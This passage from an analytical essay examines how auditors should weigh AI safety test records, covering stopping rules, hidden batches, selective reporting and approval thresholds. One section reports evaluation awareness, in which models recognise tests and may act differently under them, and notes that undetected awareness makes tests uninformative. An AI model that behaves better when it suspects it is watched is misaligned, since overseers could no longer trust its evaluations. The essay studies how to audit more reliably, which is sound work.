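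Neither rule gives any credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright argued that nobody knows how much of the failure rate a single fault accounted for, and it may have been a tiny part. They admitted that their rules also leave out a worse possibility, that the repair introduces a new fault. This omission matters more for AI, because retraining a model can change its answers to requests unrelated to the failure, while a repair to reactor software may change only a few lines. After retraining, an auditor has good reason to keep counting the old failures but much less reason to keep counting the old passes.

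### Does more data bring agreement?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of results, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, however complicated, shrinks to zero. Both people can be certain of this in advance.

The theorem requires both people's probabilities to be countably additive, which rules out priors like the one in Dubins's own example of a foregone conclusion. It also requires each person's probabilities to be absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, as QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* puts it. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that this means the two people must agree on what events are possible.

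A developer whose prior allows only failure rates of 1% and 5% doesn't meet this condition if the auditor has a uniform prior. The developer is certain that the long-run share of failures will be exactly 1% or exactly 5%, and the auditor gives that zero probability. If the model's true failure rate is 2%, the developer will settle on predicting 1% however many tests are run, while the auditor will learn to predict 2%.

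*Convergence of opinions* (2023) gives a version of the theorem in which someone bets against the two forecasters. Unless their forecasts converge, successful betting can discredit at least one of them. Here the developer loses. It gives a failure a probability of 1%, so its fair odds are 99 to 1, and someone who bets $1 on failure in every test at those odds makes an average profit of $1 a test.

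The theorem applies to the two auditors with the uniform and Beta(5,45) priors because they meet its conditions, but it doesn't give the number of tests they need to reach agreement. After 3,000 tests without a failure, both are practically certain that the rate is below 1%. However, their probabilities that it is below 0.1% are 95% and about 19% respectively, so they are about as far apart on 0.1% as they were on 1% after 300 tests. Each tenfold increase in clean tests brings them to agreement on one threshold but leaves them about as far apart on a threshold ten times stricter.

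A more serious problem for an auditor is that the theorem is about predicting further results of the same kind. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that two people can agree completely about future signals and still disagree about the fact those signals are supposed to reveal.

In their example, the truth is either A or B, and both people see the same long series of signals, each of which is either a or b. In the usual model, they know how often a turns up under A and how often under B. The long-run frequency then identifies the truth and they agree. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let both people be unsure of these frequencies, and rule none of them out. After endless signals, both know the actual frequency, r. But each person's odds on A over B are then

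prior odds × (density of r if A is true) / (density of r if B is true),

where the densities express how plausible that person found the frequency r under each hypothesis before the signals began. This ratio doesn't grow with the number of signals, so the prior odds never wash out, and the two people may also have different ratios.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, near every version of the usual model, a tiny amount of uncertainty about the signals can leave two people in substantial disagreement. In their construction, both people are nearly certain that their beliefs will end up substantially apart, even as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

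The result doesn't hold for every kind of small uncertainty. In a standard example, it depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall off for frequencies far from the expected one. Small uncertainty leaves only small disagreement if they fall off like a bell curve, but substantial disagreement can survive if they fall off more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Two people can also come close to agreeing for a long time and then drift apart, so an auditor and a developer who agree after a thousand tests may disagree after a million.

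In one of the paper's examples, inspectors are searching for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites looks like proof, but if they then find it at every site in the country, they will begin to suspect their instruments. An auditor might similarly begin to suspect the tests if a model never fails any of them.

### When the model may know it is being tested

In safety tests, as before, an unsafe model might fail 5% of the time in real use but only 1% of its tests, the same test failure rate as a safe model. The developer starts 80% sure that its model is safe and thinks an unsafe model would have a 1% chance of behaving this way. The auditor starts 50% sure and puts that chance at 20%.

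| Results so far | Developer's probability of "safe" | Auditor's probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 72 passes | 98.5% | 80.6% |
| Endless tests, 1% of them failures | 99.8% | 83.3% |

The first 72 tests raise the auditor's probability by about 31 percentage points, and the remaining tests add less than three more. By the end, both parties expect exactly one failure in every hundred further tests, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies. But their disagreement, measured in odds, has grown. The developer's odds were 4 times the auditor's before testing and are 80 times the auditor's afterwards, because the tests ruled out an openly unsafe model and left the possibility they disagreed about most.

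Tests of Anthropic's recent models give auditors a reason to take that possibility seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the line "I think you're testing me" during an evaluation, and that similar behaviour appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the behaviour an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on its next release, Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests used many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, including one designed to elicit blackmail. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in them to be representative of real situations, because its outputs often mentioned being tested.

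METR, an outside reviewer, ran into the same difficulty. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR rated its agreement with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". Its main concern was that scenarios built to tempt a model to misbehave are less informative if the model can recognise them as artificial.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The company also looked for suspicion that the model did not voice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript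 of an automated audit, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to count, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. (The 13% for Sonnet 4.5 measured something else, so the figures don't show a threefold rise.)

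A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving any better. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal states, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring, though the effect could be modest on average and still large on the few most dangerous requests. cheema complains that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published how often the model suspected a test but almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, this changed its behaviour.

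Measuring that effect would be more useful to an auditor than running another thousand ordinary tests. Suppose Birch's model recognised 43% of its 72 tests. An auditor who worries that it fails 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of everything else can learn nothing from the recognised ones. The remaining tests, about 41, give a likelihood ratio of 5.4, so an auditor who began at even odds ends at 84% instead of 95%. Birch would need about 127 clean tests in total to bring that auditor to 95%.

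This calculation assumes that the model didn't recognise the other 57% as tests. If it did, without leaving any sign that an investigator could find, none of the tests is informative, however many Birch runs. Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 was often aware of being tested without saying so. How much undetected awareness to allow for again depends on the auditor's prior, until someone compares the model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in use.

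## What if some runs are hidden, or the decision to stop rests on private knowledge?

A clean record is weaker evidence if the developer may have hidden other runs. If the developer stopped because of something only it knew, the record may be weaker or stronger evidence than it looks. The arguments for ignoring stopping rules cover neither case, because they depend on the auditor having every result and on the decision to stop revealing nothing further about the failure rate.

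### When the stopping rule cancels out

In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out when an analyst can leave the stopping rule out of the calculation, and Fletcher gives a version of their conditions. As in the argument for the stopping rule principle, the probability of a record has two parts, one for the results and one for the decisions to go on or stop:

P(record) = g × s.

For n independent tests with k failures, the data-generating part, g, is f^k × (1−f)^(n−k), where f is the failure rate. The stopping part, s, is the chance that the developer continued after each earlier test and stopped after the last.

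Suppose a developer rolls a die after every test and stops at the first six. The chance of stopping at exactly the 72nd test is (5/6)^71 × 1/6, or about 4 in 10 million. This chance is the same for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. For Birch, s is 1, because with 72 straight passes, Birch's rule was certain to continue the testing to the 72nd test and end it there.

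In Fletcher's version, s can depend on f and also on a second quantity, φ, which stands for whatever else shapes the decision, such as a budget or a private opinion about the model. The auditor can drop s if three conditions hold:

1. Once φ and the results are fixed, s does not depend on f.
2. Any value of φ can occur with any value of f.
3. f and φ are independent, so learning φ would not change anyone's probabilities for f.

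Stopping because the budget has run out normally meets all three conditions. A developer would break the second condition if it gave its longest test programme only to models it already knew failed less than 3% of the time. The auditor could then rule out a failure rate of 3% or more just from the developer's choice of programme.

These conditions even allow a developer to withhold bad records, as long as the records it shows are complete. If Alder always runs exactly 72 tests and reports them only when there are no failures, a clean report still has a likelihood ratio of 19.5. But Alder would report nothing 51.5% of the time if the model were safe and 97.5% of the time if it were unsafe, so an auditor who knows about the tests and receives no report should roughly halve the odds of safety.

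### Stopping because of an unreported result

Suppose that while Alder's official testers work through their list, an internal team runs 50 tests of its own from the same conditions and reports the results only to management. The official tally reaches 72 passes. If the internal team has found a failure by then, management ends the official testing before the official testers can find one too. Otherwise the testing continues.

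The internal team finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, if the model is safe, and 1 − 0.95^50, or 92.3%, if it is unsafe. These are the values of s for a record that ends at 72. They depend on the failure rate, so they don't cancel, and the likelihood ratio is

19.5 × (0.395/0.923) = 8.3.

A different management might stop at 72 because the internal team had found nothing and more tests seemed a waste of money. Then s is 60.5% for a safe model and 7.7% for an unsafe one, and the likelihood ratio rises to 153. The auditor would get the same ratio from 122 reported passes, because the decision to stop implies that the other 50 tests also passed. An auditor who suspects an internal result but doesn't know how management reacted to it can't tell whether to adjust the figure of 19.5 up or down.

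### A plan that reveals an opinion

Before the first test, the developer has also seen the training data and earlier versions of the model, which may affect which testing plan it chooses. Suppose the auditor believes that developers with safe models choose an open-ended plan like Birch's 30% of the time, and developers with unsafe models choose one 60% of the time. Learning that a developer chose such a plan then halves the odds of safety before any testing. After 72 passes, the overall likelihood ratio is 9.7 for that developer and 34 for one that chose a fixed number of tests.

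Berger and Wolpert suggested that a Bayesian might adjust a prior in this way if they suspect the experimenter knows something. Mayo and Kruse found this odd coming from defenders of the stopping rule principle, since it seems to admit that stopping rules matter. Fletcher replies that such a rule is informative because it breaks the third condition.

The auditor needs some basis for figures like 30% and 60%. An open-ended plan is not suspicious in itself. Fletcher describes an example of Steele's in which an experimenter pays a fixed price for each observation and a fixed penalty for a wrong conclusion. The cheapest plan on average is to stop once the evidence favours either hypothesis strongly enough, and an honest developer that pays for its tests could reasonably choose it. Birch's plan, however, has no rule for stopping when the evidence favours "unsafe", and a developer that wanted to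 find out whether its model was safe would probably have included one.

### Hidden restarts

Suppose a developer runs tests in batches of 72 and reports only that it has a clean batch. If the auditor knows that the developer ran one batch, the likelihood ratio is the usual 19.5, because a safe model has a 48.5% chance of a clean batch and an unsafe model has a 2.5% chance.

If the developer ran five batches, the auditor has learned only that at least one of the five was clean. The probability of this is one minus the probability that all five had failures:

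- safe: 1 − 0.515^5 = 0.964
- unsafe: 1 − 0.975^5 = 0.118

The likelihood ratio is 0.964/0.118, or about 8. Extra attempts greatly raise an unsafe model's chance of producing one clean batch, but they can't raise a safe model's chance much because it was already quite high.

| Batches run | Chance of a clean batch if safe | Chance of a clean batch if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from even odds |
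|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 2.5% | 19.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 4.9% | 14.9 | 94% |
| 5 | 96.4% | 11.8% | 8.1 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 22.3% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 39.6% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 92.0% | 1.1 | 52% |

As with the reactor software, a developer that keeps testing until it gets a clean batch is certain to get one, so its report is no evidence that the model is safe. An unsafe model needs about 40 batches on average, or 2,900 tests, to produce a clean one.

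Birch also tests until it likes the result, but its record includes every test from the first, whereas a developer that restarts discards its earlier failures. If that developer reports every batch, the auditor can use the ordinary calculation. Suppose two developers each run five batches of 72 tests. One has 1, 0, 1, 2 and 0 failures, and the other has 4, 3, 0, 6 and 4. Both can truthfully report a batch with no failures. But the first developer's full record, 4 failures in 360 tests, favours "safe" by about 3,800 to 1, while the second's, 17 failures in 360, favours "unsafe" by about 550,000 to 1. The auditor doesn't need to know why either developer stopped at five batches, as long as the decision depended only on these results.

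Knowing which batch was clean helps even without the failure counts. If the developer stopped at its first clean batch and that was the fifth, the four earlier batches all had failures. Each of those batches multiplies the odds of safety by 0.515/0.975, or about 0.53, which brings the ratio down from 19.5 to 1.5.

The auditor usually won't know how many batches there were. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the developer ran one batch and a 10% chance that it ran 20, whether or not the model is safe. The probability of hearing about a clean batch is then 0.9 × 0.485 + 0.1 × 1.000 = 0.536 for a safe model and 0.9 × 0.0249 + 0.1 × 0.396 = 0.062 for an unsafe one. The ratio is 8.7, so a 10% suspicion of 20 batches weakens the evidence nearly as much as knowing that there were five. The few developers who restart in this example account for most of the clean batches reported for unsafe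 models.

This suspicion hurts honest developers. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who runs one public experiment, and can then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. If the receiver knows the maximum number of private experiments, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many, even uninformative ones, and disclosing them all. If the receiver is unsure of the maximum, the sender may have no such proof, and can end up worse off than if it could commit to running no more experiments.

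In drug trials, for example, companies have a legal duty to report results but still hide or delay some of them. Of 4,209 trials due to report to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% did so within the one-year limit. AI developers mostly have weaker reporting duties, and another batch of tests costs far less than another trial.

Economists disagree about whether private experiments also hurt the decision-maker. *Whose Bias?* (2021) reviews earlier work, including one model in which private experiments are unambiguously bad for the decision-maker and others in which the decision-maker does better than with public experiments. The decision-maker may do better because a suspicious auditor will demand stronger evidence, which a developer with a safe model can often supply. An auditor who takes the clean batch at face value doesn't get this benefit.

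### Many versions, one release

So far, every batch has tested the same model. Developers also train many versions and release one. Suppose Birch trains 20 versions, runs 72 tests on each and releases one that had no failures. Whether the other 19 matter depends on what the versions have in common.

If the versions all have the same failure rate, perhaps because a flaw comes from training that they share, this is equivalent to the hidden restart, and the likelihood ratio is 2.5. Suppose instead that each version independently has an even chance of being safe. Of 20 versions, about 10 are safe, and on average 4.85 of those get a clean batch, while the 10 unsafe ones produce 0.25 clean batches. Choosing a version with a clean batch therefore raises the chance that Birch's model is safe from 50% to 95%, just as a clean batch would if Birch had trained only one version.

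The discarded versions can still change the auditor's prior. If only one version in 20 is safe, Birch will have on average 0.485 safe versions and 0.473 unsafe versions with clean results, so the one it releases is about as likely to be unsafe as safe. An auditor would suspect this after seeing that 19 versions had failed repeatedly, but not after seeing only the clean batch.

A developer can also take its good results from different versions of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If one version passes the biological weapons tests and another passes the hacking tests, there may be no version that passes both.

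### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden versions in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popularity. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

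Singh and colleagues simulated how much this raises a score, but they report about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. They also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

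LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider may test several versions, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation fails to separate choosing a version that is really better, which a leaderboard should help with, from choosing one that was lucky.

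The operators are right about that distinction, and the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the bias. But overlapping margins don't answer the complaint, because a developer can exploit random differences between identical models by choosing the highest score. The margins in the experiment were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena, new votes gradually remove this advantage, and LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A fixed tally of passes in a safety report isn't corrected this way unless someone runs new tests on the released model.

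*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions there would have to be for a published lead to stop being statistically significant. The paper suggests that an outsider could use this calculation without knowing how many versions there were. The number depends on how similarly the versions score. On a fixed set of questions, near-copies get mostly the same ones right, so trying more of them adds little to the best score. Depending on how similar the versions are assumed to be, the best of 27 needs the same lead to be significant as the best of 5 to 19 independent versions.

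Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 cases on another leaderboard in which a model ranked just above a rival from a different provider. In 391 of these, the lead was not significant even if there were no hidden versions. The top model's lead was significant. In their basic calculation, it would remain so with 13 to 17 hidden versions under two of their assumptions about similarity, but not with 27.

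An auditor can ask the same question about a clean batch. If they began at even odds and want to be 90% sure of safety, they need a likelihood ratio of at least 9. The ratio is 9.7 if the developer ran four batches in total and 8.1 if it ran five, so the evidence is strong enough only if the developer hid no more than three batches besides the clean one. The auditor can then judge whether that is plausible for this developer.

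### Fixing the model until it passes

Developers normally repair a model in response to its test results, but Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover versions created this way. Suppose Birch has a fixed set of 72 test prompts. Its model fails 4 of them, which favours "unsafe" by about 38 to 1. Birch retrains the model on those 4 prompts, runs the set again and repeats this until the model passes all 72.

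The final 72 passes have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the model would pass all 72 whether the repairs taught it to avoid the whole class of mistakes or only to recognise those 4 prompts. Birch would have continued until it got 72 passes in either case. If the model learned only to recognise the 4 prompts, it still fails 5% of the prompts that Birch never tried. The original 4 failures remain evidence about the old version, and about the new one to the extent that the repairs failed to generalise. To find out how well they generalised, someone would have to test the new version on prompts that played no part in the repair. If it passes 72 such prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio of 19.5 applies again.

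Training on prompts that resemble the tests can also make a result misleading. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, and compared each copy with a rival model on 500 separate prompts from the same source. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the one with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On a general test of knowledge, the two scored 66.5% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI system had judged the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. For a safety audit, it matters more that the large improvement on Arena prompts didn't carry over to the knowledge test. A repaired model may likewise fail less often on the developer's kind of test but just as often under the conditions in the safety claim.

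The model can also change after the last test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of them published enough for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. All nine label their models with versions or dates, but only five document a way for customers to stay on one fixed version. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Companies can also change a model's instructions or safety filters without changing the model or its label. An auditor who accepts 72 passes as evidence about the system in use therefore relies on the developer's word that it is the system that was tested. New tests by outsiders would help, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict such testing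 or could discourage it.

### Selective reporting of safety tests

Companies have an obvious reason to report leaderboard scores selectively, since good scores help sell a model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies are selective about safety tests, because they can't count unpublished results. Recent work shows mainly that little prevents it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration, in which researchers file their plan before collecting data, as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Without a filed plan, a developer can run extra batches, or score the same answers in several ways and keep the most favourable score. The paper identifies 29 kinds of choice an analyst must make when testing how the software around a model affects its safety, and finds that the choice of scoring method alone can create an apparent effect or reverse it.

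*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting evaluations. The form includes questions about whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the results come from a version other than the released one. An auditor would learn about hidden runs from a truthful answer to the first question, but would still need their results to calculate a likelihood ratio.

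Developers' promises to disclose evaluation results vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published safety policies on this commitment. The scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%, and Google DeepMind at 43%. Anthropic earned its score partly by promising to give the public summaries. In such a summary, a developer could truthfully report that the model passed 72 tests in a row without mentioning that this was the twentieth attempt.

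## What if the developer knows the auditor's approval threshold?

A developer that knows the threshold, and wants approval whether or not its model is safe, will stop testing as soon as the auditor's posterior reaches that threshold. If tests cost nothing, the developer wins approval with probability p/q, where p is the auditor's prior that the model is safe and q is the threshold. By the bound on misleading a Bayesian, no developer can do better. The auditor isn't deceived, but approves some unsafe models they would reject if they knew the truth.

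Approval thresholds are sometimes public. *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) gives the example of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, which regulators authorised because the posterior probability that its efficacy was above 30% had passed 99.5%.

### Stopping at the threshold

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that wants an evaluator to approve a new drug. If we apply this setup to safety tests, the developer has an AI model that is either safe or unsafe. The developer pays for the tests, publishes each result immediately and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the model is safe. The auditor pays nothing for the tests, gains from approving a safe model and loses from approving an unsafe one. A rejection is worth zero to both, and both prefer an early approval to a late one.

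The developer and the auditor start with the same belief and see the same results, so they always agree on how probable it is that the model is safe. Evidence arrives continuously, and this probability moves up and down without jumps. The developer keeps testing while the probability lies between two levels. If it falls to the lower level, the developer gives up, because the chance of approval no longer justifies the cost of more tests. If it rises to the upper level, the auditor approves the model.

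Suppose a wrong approval does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the probability of safety is q, approval is worth q − 19(1−q) to the auditor on average, which is zero at q = 95%. Suppose also that the developer can ask for approval only once, and the auditor must then say yes or no. At 95%, approving is no worse on average for the auditor than refusing, so the developer stops testing at exactly that point, because more tests would cost money and might turn up a failure.

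If tests are free and nobody is in a hurry, the developer never gives up. The posterior either reaches q or sinks towards zero. Its average over all possible outcomes must equal the prior p, so if P is the chance of approval,

P × q + (1−P) × 0 = p, and therefore P = p/q.

If the auditor starts at even odds and approves at 95%, the developer wins approval 52.6% of the time. In pass/fail tests, the figure is a little lower because the last pass can push the posterior slightly above 95%. If the auditor's prior is already above the threshold, the developer has no reason to run any tests.

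### Why the auditor isn't deceived

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, had found the same probability for a prosecutor who can choose any investigation but must report its outcome honestly. The judge starts out 30% sure that the defendant is guilty and convicts at 50%. Out of 100 such defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, which is 0.3/0.5 of the total.

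The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and correctly believes that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty. But the investigation doesn't improve the verdicts. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, the judge is still right in 70, made up of 30 convictions and 40 acquittals.

By choosing when to stop testing, developers can reduce the auditor's gain from the tests to almost nothing while publishing every result. Out of 1,000 models, half of them safe, the auditor approves 500 safe ones and about 26 unsafe ones. If approving an unsafe model does 19 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, the harm from the 26 cancels the good from the 500, so the auditor does no better than by rejecting every model. Suppose instead that each developer had to run exactly 200 tests, and that safe models fail 1% of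 tests and unsafe ones fail 5%. The auditor would approve models with three failures or fewer, which lets through about 429 safe models and four or five unsafe ones. Counting each safe approval as a gain of 1 and each unsafe approval as a loss of 19, the auditor would gain about 343.

Henry and Ottaviani showed that a developer doesn't need to commit to an investigation in advance, as the prosecutor does. If it decides from moment to moment whether to continue, its success rate approaches p/q as the costs of research and delay shrink to zero.

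A developer that can choose when to stop testing may gain nothing by also blurring its results. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, studied a sender who can both add noise to the evidence and choose when to stop. They found that the sender does best by keeping the evidence fully clear and persuading only by choosing when to stop. Noise makes the time needed to reach a given set of posteriors longer or less predictable, and delay hurts the sender at a rate that never falls. The result excludes some unusual policies, in which the public at times learns faster than it would from the raw evidence. So a rule that makes developers publish everything may prevent concealment without affecting their ability to persuade by choosing when to stop.

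### Who sets the standard

An auditor who can refuse approval and wait for more tests is in a stronger position. At a 95% probability that the model is safe, the auditor expects no net benefit from approving it, so they lose nothing by waiting, and the developer pays for the extra tests. The auditor therefore requires a higher probability, up to the point where the harm from delaying a probably safe model outweighs the value of more evidence. The developer anticipates this and stops testing sooner after bad results, because approval now requires stronger evidence.

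In Henry and Ottaviani's remaining arrangement, the auditor commits to a standard before testing starts. The auditor's best choice is a standard above 95% but below the one they would require without a commitment. Lowering the standard slightly from the no-commitment level barely hurts the auditor, who was nearly indifferent about the last few tests. But it makes the developer noticeably more willing to continue after bad results, and the auditor values that extra evidence. Both sides do better than in the arrangement where the auditor simply waits. The commitment has to be binding because the auditor will want to ask for more evidence once the results reach the agreed standard.

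The developer decides when to give up in all three arrangements. The single request leads to the most wrong approvals and the fewest abandoned safe models. Waiting without a commitment leads to the opposite, and commitment falls in between on both counts.

Henry and Ottaviani match the arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to sell a drug, and doctors and patients judged it on the evidence available. A 1938 law set up a formal approval process, under which the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. Amendments in 1962 allowed the agency to set standards in advance.

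### When tests are expensive

If tests are free and delay does no harm, a committed auditor can insist on near certainty, and both kinds of error disappear. This is clearly better than the single request. But Henry and Ottaviani found that the single request is better when research is expensive enough, provided that the developer's gains and costs count as well as the auditor's.

The table shows an example from their model. Both sides start at even odds, and delay carries no penalty. The auditor gains 1 from a right approval and loses 19 from a wrong one, while the developer gains 5 from any approval. With cheap tests, a developer that can make a single request expects to spend about 3.5% of what approval is worth to it. With expensive tests, which cost ten times as much each, it expects to spend about 20%.

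| Tests | Arrangement | Approval at | Developer gives up at | Unsafe models approved | Safe models abandoned | Combined gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Single request | 95% | 1% | 5.2% | 1% | 2.43 |
| Cheap | Commitment | 99.999% | 1.2% | 0.001% | 1.2% | 2.57 |
| Expensive | Single request | 95% | 12.6% | 4.5% | 14% | 1.27 |
| Expensive | Commitment | 99.65% | 20% | 0.3% | 25% | 0.92 |

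(The table leaves out waiting without a commitment. If delay costs nothing, the auditor would never stop asking for more tests, and a developer that foresaw this wouldn't start.)

When tests are expensive, the single request is better for two reasons. The developer ignores what the auditor would gain from more evidence, so it already abandons too many safe models, and a strict standard makes it abandon even more. The auditor ignores the developer's costs and gain from approval, so it insists on more certainty than is worthwhile for the two together.

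The reversal depends on counting the developer's gain. With expensive tests, the auditor's share of the total is zero under the single request and 0.35 under commitment. An auditor who answers only to the people a model might harm should prefer commitment however much the tests cost, because the auditor could always commit to 95% if that were best. Henry and Ottaviani's argument is more relevant to a government that also cares whether useful models reach the market.

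### Standards that bend, and standards for designs

An auditor who commits to an approval rule in advance can do better than by using one fixed standard. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, found that the best policy lowers the standard as the evidence gets worse. The auditor keeps the original standard until the developer is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the developer testing. If the results improve, the standard stays where it is, and it falls again only if the evidence reaches a new low. Once the evidence falls below a certain point, the auditor lets the developer quit.

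Under this policy, a model that failed several early tests and then recovered could be approved at a lower posterior than one that did well throughout. Wrong approvals also become more common after long periods of testing. An auditor might find the policy hard to defend in public, although it produces more evidence than a fixed standard would.

McClellan also considered a developer that knows more than the auditor when testing starts. The auditor may then do best to offer a fast track, with a low approval standard that jumps if the evidence falls to a set level. A developer that exaggerated its confidence is more likely to trigger the higher standard, so it has less to gain from exaggerating.

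Adusumilli and Vemulapati warn that developers who can choose any testing plan will stop as soon as the auditor is indifferent, and the tests may then do less good than a conventional trial of fixed size. They propose that the developer submit its whole plan before testing, and that the auditor accept any plan whose expected benefit reaches a stated minimum. That minimum could be the benefit of a fixed-size trial, such as the 343 from the 200-test rule. The developer could still stop early when the results were clear, but it couldn't plan to stop every time at 95%.

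The auditor doesn't need to know the developer's costs or motives, which the developer could misrepresent. In a numerical study based on past clinical trials, Adusumilli and Vemulapati found that plans of this kind needed over 48% fewer participants on average than conventional trials with the same benefit. The two sides do have to agree on a prior, because the expected benefit of a plan depends on how many models are safe to begin with. If the developer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe and the auditor thinks 10%, they will disagree about which plans reach the minimum.

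### What each side expects from the tests

Suppose that the developer starts out 90% confident that the model is safe and the auditor 10%, and that each knows the other's prior. The developer can test for free until the auditor's posterior reaches the 95% threshold. Reasoning correctly from their different priors, the auditor gives the developer at most a 10.5% chance of success, while the developer gives itself about 90%, because it is certain to succeed if the model is safe.

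Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, point out that people who disagree about the truth also disagree about how likely each test result is, even if they fully understand the test. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved what follows from this for expected posteriors. Each party expects a test to move the other's opinion, on average, towards its own prior, and expects a more informative test to move it further. ("More informative" has a strict meaning here: adding noise to the better test's results would reproduce the results of the worse one.)

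Take a batch of 72 tests that the developer reports only as clean or not clean. The auditor goes from 10% to 68.4% after a clean batch and to 5.5% after one with failures. The developer thinks that the chance of a clean batch is

0.9 × 0.485 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.439,

so it expects the auditor's posterior to average

0.439 × 68.4% + 0.561 × 5.5% = 33%.

The auditor thinks the chance of a clean batch is only 7.1%. The same calculation gives an average of 10%, exactly where the auditor started. The auditor expects the developer to come down from 90% to about 84% on average.

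The test becomes more informative if the developer reports the number of failures instead of only "clean" or "not clean". The developer then expects the auditor to reach about 41%, or 90% with endless tests, while the auditor still expects to stay at 10%. Both sides predict that the gap will shrink, but each expects most of the change to come from the other.

Raising the auditor's expected confidence doesn't necessarily make approval more likely. One batch of 72 can never raise this auditor's confidence above 68.4%, so the developer can expect to more than triple that confidence and still be certain of rejection.

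The theorem assumes that neither side changes its mind merely on hearing the other's prior, and that both agree on how probable each result is if the model is safe and if it is unsafe. With only two possibilities, it needs no further restriction on the test or on how the priors differ. With many possible failure rates, it has two more conditions:

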